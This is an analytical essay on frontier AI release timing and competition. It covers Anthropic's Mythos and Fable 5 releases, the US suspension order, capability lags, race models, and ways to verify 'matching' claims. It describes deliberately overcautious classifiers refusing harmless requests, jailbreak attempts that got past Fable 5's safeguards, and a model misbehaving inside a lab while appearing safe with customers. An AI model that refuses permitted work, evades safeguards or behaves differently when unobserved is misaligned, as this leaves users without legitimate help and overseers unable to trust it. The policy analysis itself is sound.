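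The two models' results matched partly because AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview. In a later AISI test, a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. So 16 days is a reasonable estimate of the lag in finding flaws, but it underestimates the lag in carrying out whole attacks.

The best candidate for a match on exploitation is GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models that OpenAI previewed in June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes it as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test built from real flaws in browser software, while producing about a third as much output. The comparison is OpenAI's own and covers only one test. In trials on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself. If the comparison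 is right, OpenAI had roughly caught up on this skill after 80 days and was selling the model after 93.

#### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public, when no one else was selling a model as good at exploiting flaws. Anthropic said it had kept Mythos Preview from the public until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and that it now had them. It could meet this condition through its own work, unlike in 2022, when it had waited for a rival's launch.

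Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tests when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

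Anthropic had therefore released most of the model's abilities but not the one it was worried about. It had deliberately set the classifiers to be overcautious, so biologists and security workers had many harmless requests refused. Anthropic still released Mythos 5, with its hacking safeguards lifted, only to approved partners.

#### The government's restrictions

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

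The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that other models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the exploit code, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings.

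Anthropic had made a strong marginal-risk argument to the government. If its tests were right, taking Fable 5 off the market protected nobody from the technique in the report, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. The argument did not get the order lifted straight away. Anthropic worked with officials for more than two weeks and trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers had Fable 5 back the next day, after 19 days without it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

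The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted the model released only to government-approved partners, and that they had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed, but said such arrangements should not become normal. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). General release followed on 9 July, after CAISI had done more testing.

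It isn't clear how much choice OpenAI had. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that companies alone decide when to release their models and that an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing. But the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think that a government request wasn't optional.

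For about five days at the end of June, the government was holding back both leading labs at once, which neither lab could have brought about alone. OpenAI's delay lasted only 13 days, from preview to general release. Anthropic had to obey an order, while OpenAI was, at least officially, cooperating by choice.

### What the time was worth

Anthropic's restraint gave defenders between 16 days and seven months of extra time, depending on the attacker. By 23 April, an attacker who could get past OpenAI's safeguards had a tool about as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws. One who couldn't get past any closed lab's safeguards had to wait until November for an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

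The companies in Project Glasswing made good use of the first two months. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI models had done a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks, though it was using OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers.

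It is unclear how much of this to credit to Anthropic's restraint, because spending on the search rose at the same time. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearest advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both matter because people with limited time have to check what the AI reports.

Finding a flaw also helps only once the repair reaches users. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used the open model GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A head start spent finding and repairing flaws can therefore leave users who update slowly worse off, because attackers can use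 each published repair to locate the flaw.

In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its own safeguards. This may be the most dependable use of a delay, because a lab can refuse to sell a model until its filters work, even though it can't make a hospital install updates. GPT-2's delay produced a detector and some research, but nobody needed either very urgently.

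### How far apart the leading labs are

Release dates for single capabilities are incomplete, so it helps to compare overall scores. Epoch AI's general index can be used to measure how long Anthropic took to match each new OpenAI record, leaving out OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions. Scores are in brackets, and differences of up to 0.2 points count as a tie.

| OpenAI's model | Anthropic's first model at that level | Lag in days |
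|---|---|---|
| o3, 16 April 2025 (147.3) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 (147.2) | 166 |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150.0) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 (149.9) | 109 |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 (153.7) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 (155.3) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 (155.9) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 (156.2) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 (156.1) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 (156.2) | 42 |

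Anthropic's lag fell from more than five months to about six weeks. These figures are rough, because the uncertainty around each score spans about ten points. Without the allowance for ties, the lag would still shrink, from 222 days behind o3 to 182 days behind GPT-5.

Other American labs were close too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 had 62 days earlier.

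OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-5.5 a week after Opus 4.7 came out, but Anthropic was ahead again 47 days later, in June. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic held the top two places on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with Fable 5 four points ahead of Opus 4.8.

This history affects how surprising Mythos Preview was. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes an analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argued that the model was ahead of Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. In his view, Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the analysis meant much. Epoch AI's scores for 2025 fit Naam's account of general ability, but they are weak evidence about hacking, where Mythos Preview was ahead of the industry's trend.

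With gaps this small, a lab that holds back a release for six weeks can lose its lead, and customers can still get a comparable model from another developer.

### How far behind open models are

Estimates for open weights differ more, mainly because they measure different skills:

| Date of estimate | Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
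| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | 93 days |

Open models seem to be three or four months behind overall and further behind in hacking, the skill that worried Anthropic in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out after the October estimate, may have narrowed the hacking gap.

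Raschka's 93-day figure applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the start of December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had only reached the level of Claude Fable 5, which was then 177 days old. On these figures, the US government would gain nothing by stopping American companies from publishing weights if it could not stop Chinese companies too, because the Chinese models arrive about three months earlier.

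The gap also changes from day to day. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. A month later no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing until one does. Quoting only the gap on release day therefore makes open models look closer than they usually are.

A second reason to treat Raschka's lags as low estimates is that he counts back to the first closed model that matched *or exceeded* the open one. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January and its successor scores 110 in May. An open model that scores 101 in July counts as two months behind, although it is barely better than the closed model from six months earlier.

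This probably explains a disagreement over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, which is the time since OpenAI launched GPT-4o that May. SemiAnalysis, which compares models on the tests of their own era, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o's launch. Llama may have been better than the closed models before GPT-4o but not as good as GPT-4o.

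A steady lag can also hide a growing difference in what the models can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are 4.4 months behind, and that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

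If closed models began doubling every three months and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to about 2.8. Followers would still be 4.4 months behind, but their models would be further below the best one on sale when released.

Mozilla found that at the start of September the four highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader but cost 60% as much. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year, and people who run such a model at home don't need an account with any company.

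## Whether matching a rival makes the others go faster

Short gaps between competing releases don't alone show that the leading labs speed each other up. If a follower's launch does speed up the other labs, the harm could be much larger than any harm its own customers do with the product, because labs would have less time for safety work on every later model.

### How a second seller could speed up the field

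Matching a rival most directly affects the company that launched first. While it has the only product of its kind, it can take its time over the next model. Once a competitor sells something as good, customers start to leave, and the company may try to win them back by launching that model early or testing it less.

Matching a rival can also cut prices. Pan (潘), in *从“减速”到“加油”*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and cut its price for cached reads (text the model has already processed) by 75%. Pan saw this as an attempt to keep business customers. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. When prices fall, people use AI for more things, and companies that have rebuilt their work around it want the next version too.

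A lab that sells a matching product to pay for safety research also earns money to build stronger models. This is the most certain of the effects of matching a rival, because it doesn't depend on how anyone else reacts. Wang, Hu and Vinn (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in July.

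Investors may also put in more money. A second successful company gives them another place to invest and suggests that the first company's success was not a fluke.

### The argument that equal rivals slow each other down

In 2024, one defender of Claude 3 argued instead that Anthropic would slow the race to superintelligence by matching GPT-4. The defender reasoned that if OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices, and investors would give it a huge sum in the hope of sharing the profits. If several companies had comparable products, investors couldn't tell which would win and would expect lower profits from whichever did. They would split their money, and each company would get much less than a dominant OpenAI would have. The defender was addressing people who feared future systems, and accepted that anyone worried about the chatbots already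 on sale might reasonably not want more of them.

Whether competition leaves less money for training depends partly on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose one firm sells 10 billion units of AI work a year at $1 each, and each unit costs 20 cents to supply. Then a second firm matches it, they split the market equally, and the price drops to 50 cents.

| | Units sold | Left for training in total | Left for each firm |
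|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 10 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Two firms, use rises by half | 15 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Two firms, use triples | 30 billion | $9 billion | $4.5 billion |

If use triples, the two firms together have slightly more to spend than the single firm had, but neither can afford as large a training run. Competition then slows progress if progress depends mainly on the largest run, and speeds it up if the total amount of research matters more. The firms also compete for chips and researchers, which are scarce in the short run, so the follower gets some of those the leader would have had.

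Later events have not supported the argument very well. Several roughly equal companies did emerge, and investors kept funding them, as Anthropic's record stock market listing showed. Wang and colleagues found that investors expect the lead to pass back and forth between companies, so any advantage may be short-lived. The defender of Claude 3 had predicted that investors would think this, but some of them planned to invest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A single dominant company might have attracted even more money, but there is no way to check.

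The Reuters report also has some evidence for the defender. Rising interest rates and tough competition from open models, especially Chinese ones, were pressing the leading companies to produce cash sooner, and Anthropic was discussing how to balance spending on new releases against profitability. This is roughly the effect the defender described, but much of the pressure came from cheap models that anyone can download. A closed follower charging prices similar to the leader's would presumably cause less of it.

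Some people thought that having more equally capable companies would make an agreement to stop less likely. The defender also had a reply to this, which was that no agreement was in prospect anyway. That was fair in 2024, but by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slower pace, and each additional company at the frontier is one more that has to agree.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

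The best-known formal model of an AI race is about caution instead of money. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions hold a team back, so:

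score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and from then on only that team's caution matters. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

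Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any capabilities, not even its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε × 1/*n*. It has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

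*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (*e* × *n*)

This holds as long as µ is less than *e* × *n*. Above that, every team takes full precautions.

If two teams both chose a safety level of 0.8, with µ and *e* equal to 1, either could gain by lowering it, because the benefit per unit of safety given up (0.8) would exceed the loss (0.5). They stop lowering it at 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each has less to lose by lowering safety, because it would win only a fifth of the time anyway. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

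#### What the teams know about each other

The result changes when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', because more capable teams then take more precautions. In the two-team example, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

When every team knows every capability, the leader takes as much care as its lead allows:

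leader's safety = lead over the second team / *e*

Safety can't go above 1. The average lead between two teams is one third when µ is 1, so the chance of disaster is again 67%. Other values of *e* and µ give different results:

| Teams | *e* | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
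| Two | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safer when µ is higher, because skill then counts for more and corner-cutting for less. Lower enmity (*e*) also makes it safer. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but not always. If µ is 10, *e* is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

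"Racing to the Precipice", which models a race to build AI, finds that, surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. This is of little use to AI companies, because they can hardly avoid learning how good their own models are.

#### What the model implies about matching

The formula for the leader's safety illustrates the main fear about followers, which is that catching up makes the leader less careful. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a rival narrows the gap to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%.

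But the rival closes the gap by becoming more capable, whether or not it sells anything. If it trains an equally good system and keeps it private, it is just as likely to win. Releasing the system only shows the leader how close the rival is. In the table, that roughly means moving from the column where each team knows only its own capability to the one where each knows every team's. This makes no difference in the first two rows, raises the danger in the third and lowers it in the last. So the model supports the worry about training a system to rival the leader's much more clearly than the worry about releasing it.

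The model also leaves out most of what makes a release different from winning. Its race ends when one team builds AI, whereas real labs launch a product, watch rivals match it and carry on. Nobody in the model earns money from a launch or learns from an accident. All the teams choose at once, so none can move first or respond to another. The model doesn't include time, so a team can "hurry" only by taking fewer precautions. A careful team also can't persuade others to be careful, which rules out a race to the top. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version could include moves over time and uncertain information about capabilities. The model is a good reason to think that caution is more likely to lose a team the race when its lead is narrow, but it can't be used to estimate how much one more release would matter.

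### How rivals have reacted

Dates can show that one launch came after another, but not why. Executives or unnamed staff can give a reason, though they may be mistaken or may benefit from giving a particular answer. The best evidence is an internal record, written at the time, of the decision and the reason for it.

| What happened | What a rival did next | Evidence that the first caused the second |
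|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google reassigned teams and planned more than 20 AI products | Documented cause |
| Google released Gemini 3, November 2025 | OpenAI shifted staff to improving ChatGPT | Documented cause, from a leaked memo |
| The same release | OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-5.2 | Testimony, partly disputed |
| Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5, summer 2026 | OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, then launched it in September | Timing |
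| OpenAI launched Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic considered releasing a new model | Testimony from unnamed sources |

#### Google and ChatGPT

Google's reaction is the best documented. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* describes how Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reassigned several departments to AI products within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, based on internal memos and audio obtained by the New York Times. About a month later, Deccan Herald carried the Times's account of a slide presentation in which Google planned more than 20 new products and a search engine with chatbot features for 2023. The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that all Google services with more than a billion users had to include generative AI within months.

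Google also became less cautious. According to The New York Times, the presentation described a "Green Lane" for faster approval by the staff who check that products are fair and ethical, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. This is close to what the race model predicts. Pichai has since said, according to Fortune (2025), that Google would have launched its chatbot some months later if its rival had not launched first. This is an executive's recollection, but it is one of the few estimates of how much sooner a company launched because of a rival.

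#### OpenAI and Gemini 3

ChatGPT was a new kind of product, so Google's alarm at it is weak evidence about what happens when a company only matches a rival. Gemini 3 is a closer case because Google had been behind OpenAI for most of 2025, but with that model Google took the lead rather than just catching up.

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Gemini 3 came out, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told Fortune (2025) that a big part of the code red was "starting to push on the rate" of improvement in the models. He also said that calling a code red was a standard business practice.

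This is harder to interpret because OpenAI sped up work on its chatbot partly by delaying agents, which act on their own and are probably riskier than a chatbot. So a competitor's release can change what a lab works on as well as how fast it works.

It is less clear whether Gemini 3 led OpenAI to launch GPT-5.2 sooner, on 11 December. The Verge's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* reported that competitive pressure had moved the launch to earlier in the month. But Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the model was a direct result of the code red. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI couldn't have built the model in the ten days after the memo but could have launched a nearly finished one early. If so, it probably launched a few weeks early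 at most, though it might otherwise have spent those weeks on testing.

#### Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down when a simple account of the race would predict it to speed up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August that the company was pausing some of its work on models and slowing the release of Astra. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 at the time and had said days earlier that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, so OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to hurry.

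OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, a little over two weeks after announcing the pause. It may have finished the safety work by then, or competition may have cut the work short. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI-safety non-profit Fathom, had told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment, but the dates don't show which mattered more here.

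Astra then put pressure on Anthropic. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Wang and colleagues reported, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expense-management company, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between models, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

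The sources gave a competitive motive, which makes this stronger evidence than the timing alone. But they described something Anthropic was only considering. One of them said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision, and some investors didn't see Astra as much of a threat. Anthropic declined to comment. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 by late October, but that doesn't show that Astra brought a launch forward, because leading labs usually have another model on the way.

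Amodei had asked companies to slow the improvement of their models, and selling an existing model doesn't improve it, so he was not quite contradicting himself either. But selling it brings in money for the next model and gives competitors a reason to respond, so the report was still awkward for him.

In both documented cases, the company that caused the alarm had launched something new or taken the lead. Astra, too, had done more than catch up, since it was winning customers from Anthropic. Reporters are more likely to hear about a code red than about a quiet change of schedule, so milder reactions may have gone unrecorded. Still, a follower that stays slightly behind probably provokes its rivals much less than one that overtakes them. But staying slightly behind is difficult, as the dispute over Claude 3 showed.

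### Models that labs use but don't sell

A lab can also speed up AI by using an unreleased model to build its successor. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes estimates from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems accounted for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If those figures are roughly right, holding a model back from customers does not affect most of the company's work and may free some chips for it.

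Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to add a condition to Amodei's proposed waiting period. Every lab in the industry would have to keep a new model on public sale for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Anthropic, for example, could not have used Mythos for AI research unless Fable, the same model with stricter safeguards, was also available to the public.

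Labs could still take as long as they liked to make a model safe to sell. The public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to build their next model during the wait.

#### Patel's case

Patel's main argument is that using a model to build its successor is the most dangerous thing a lab can do with it. If the lab can't trust its monitoring to catch a customer making a weapon, it can't trust that monitoring to catch a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training data. He compares such a lab to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with the baby.

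He also expects labs to sell less and less of what they build. To release a model, a company has to build filters, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, deal with lawyers and train the model on tasks its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. This takes effort away from building the next model. If new releases replace many office workers, they may also provoke the public and the government. The company could also come to expect far more money from reaching superintelligence first than from selling today's models. The rule would force it to keep showing people what it had.

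Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, made a similar proposal a week earlier. He would let labs use only publicly released models for their internal research, and thinks that the delay before release intensifies the race unnecessarily. That is plausible, because a company that can't see what its rivals have may assume the worst. But in the race model, better information about rivals lowers the danger only when enmity is low, and can raise it when enmity is high.

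#### Objections

AdamYedidia found most of this convincing, but doubted that a period of public use without trouble would be much evidence that a model was safe to use for building its successor. Customers mostly give a model short jobs with limited access. Inside a lab, it might work for weeks on the code and data that will shape the next model. A model that behaves well with customers could still misbehave inside the lab, especially if it can tell the two settings apart.

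Patel also goes too far when he says that the problems of public release are a subset of the problems of internal use. Both require good monitoring and a model that doesn't deceive people. But a public model has to withstand strangers who spend months trying to get past its safeguards, while a lab can choose which staff use an internal one. A model that never acts against its developer's wishes could still be very useful to a criminal. For that reason, Mythos Preview was arguably too dangerous to sell in April 2026, but that doesn't mean it was too dangerous to help with research. Patel's argument is strong when the lab is worried about the model itself, but weaker when it is worried about customers misusing it.

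The rule could also make labs hurry to launch. The 90 days would start on release day, so a lab that spent two extra months on its safeguards would start building its next model two months later than a careless rival. Every launch would also bring in revenue and alarm competitors. The rule would probably still slow the field overall, because 90 days is a long wait when the leading labs are only weeks or a few months apart, but it would slow the careful labs most.

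A 90-day delay before using a model to build anything stronger would fit well with a policy of following. A lab that wouldn't sell a model until a rival had sold a comparable one would have to wait for that rival before the 90 days began, so its promise would cover internal use as well as sales. This would be a serious disadvantage for the lab, since a competitor that released first could start on its next model first.

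Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, would go much further and require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Companies could still keep research models private. The rule might slow the field by cutting off revenue, because few customers would pay much extra for a model that anyone could run. But rivals would get each new model on the day it came out, and nobody could withdraw a dangerous one. Companies would also have a strong reason to stop selling their best models, an outcome Patel wants to prevent.

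Others would restrict research instead of release. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the view of Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to stop improving the algorithms behind the strongest models until security and alignment are ready. That would slow leaders and followers alike, whatever they sold, without anyone first having to put a dangerous model on the market. But it would be much harder to enforce than limits on release, because a company can easily improve a training method without outsiders noticing, while a product launch is public.

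## How an outsider could check that a release only matches

A lab's claim that its product only matches what a rival already sells is hard for an outsider to check, because the lab usually chooses the rival, the tests and the meaning of "matches". The dispute over Claude 3 was hard to settle partly because Anthropic had never stated what result would count as being ahead.

A lab that wanted outsiders to believe it could publish a rule before it knew how its next model would score. The rule would need six parts:

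| Part | What the lab might write | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison models | The newest version of each rival model on general sale on a named date | The lab compares its model with a year-old version of the rival's |
| Tests | One test for each dangerous skill, such as exploiting software flaws | A tie on an overall score hides a lead in hacking |
| Margin | No more than 5 percentage points above the best comparison model | The lab can call any lead small |
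| Safeguards | The same team spends the same number of hours attacking both products | The lab matches the skill but sells it with weaker filters |
| Judge | A named outside organisation runs the tests and publishes the results | The lab marks its own work |
| Consequence | The lab delays the launch, or withdraws the product if it fails a later test | Failing costs the lab nothing |

The judge's verdict must also bind someone who can stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

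### Showing that two scores match

In a made-up example, the best model on sale solves 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, and a lab's new model solves 62%. The lab's rule allows a new model to score up to 5 points higher than the best one on sale, so this one seems to pass.

But both scores are estimates, and a different set of similar tasks would have given slightly different ones. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. Suppose it is 3 points for each score:

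standard error of the difference = √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

upper bound on the difference = 2 + 1.645 × 4.2 ≈ 9 points

The multiplier 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, so the true difference would exceed the bound in about 5% of such tests. The new model could plausibly be 9 points better than its rival, which is above the limit of 5, so the lab has not shown a match. If the standard error on each score were 1 point, the upper bound would fall to about 4.3 points and the lab would have shown a match.

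This is a one-sided form of the equivalence test, which drug regulators use to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original.

As with the uplift trials, a finding of "no significant difference" would not be enough. It means only that the results don't contradict the assumption that the models are equal, and a lab could get that result by testing badly. The table shows what happens to the same 2-point lead as the measurements improve:

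| Standard error of each score | Upper bound on the lead | Significantly better? | Match shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9.0 points | No | No |
| 1 point | 4.3 points | No | Yes |
| 0.3 points | 2.7 points | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the new model could have scored 66% without being significantly better. In the last row, the test is precise enough to detect a lead well inside the permitted margin. A significance test would therefore be easier for the lab to pass with a less precise measurement, whereas an equivalence test requires the lab to show that any lead is within the margin.

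#### What precision costs

If each task is scored pass or fail, a standard error of 3 points requires about 270 tasks, and one of 1 point requires about 2,400. Real hacking tests are often much smaller. CAISI's comparison of Kimi K3 with its rivals used 41 flaws in Chrome. On a test of that size, the upper bound in the example would be about 20 points.

Testers can save a lot of work by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the two models get different results on only 8% of 270 tasks. The standard error of the difference then falls from 4.2 points to about 1.7, and the upper bound on the difference falls to about 4.8, which is just low enough for the claim to pass.

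The task-by-task results also show what the release would add. In this example, the new model solves about 13 tasks that the older one fails, and fails about 8 that the older one solves. Some of these differences are luck, so the testers should repeat those tasks. Any of the 13 that still only the new model can solve are new abilities for an attacker, even though the overall scores match.

#### Ways to pass unfairly

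A lab could gain several points by comparing its model with whichever rival scored highest. Suppose five rival models each have a true score of 60%, measured with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the five measured scores will average about 63.5%, which would let the lab release a model about 3.5 points better than any rival's. The judge can prevent this by using one round of tests to choose the comparison model and a second round to score it.

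A lab can also raise its chance of passing by retaking the test. A model whose true lead is exactly 5 points has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts. The judge should therefore publish every attempt.

An honest lab can also fail through bad luck. If a model that matches its rivals has a 90% chance of passing each test and must pass five, its chance of passing them all is 59%. The lab could improve its chances by paying for larger tests. Otherwise it would sometimes have to wait even though it had no lead, which is probably acceptable if it lets others trust the lab's claim.

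### Which measure to use

An overall index is convenient because testing groups already publish scores for most leading models, but the scores are too imprecise to confirm a small lead. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.1, with a range of 151.3 to 155.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, launched 23 days later, scores 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2. OpenAI's model is probably better, but it could be level with Google's or several points ahead. A point on the index also doesn't correspond to any particular amount of danger, so it would be hard to justify a margin of two points over one of five.

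METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is more than six times the bottom, so METR couldn't have confidently distinguished Mythos Preview from a rival's model with half or twice its horizon. More long tasks would narrow the range, but they have to be written, and skilled people have to be paid to attempt them. The tasks are also mostly software work, so the measure would reveal little about a model's grasp of biology.

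Tests of a single dangerous skill are best for this comparison because they measure what the lab claims to match. But models soon score close to the maximum on these tests, and two models that do so look equal even if one is more capable. A lab that wanted to show a match could choose an old, easy test, so the judge should reject any test that the best comparison model has nearly solved.

#### Training compute

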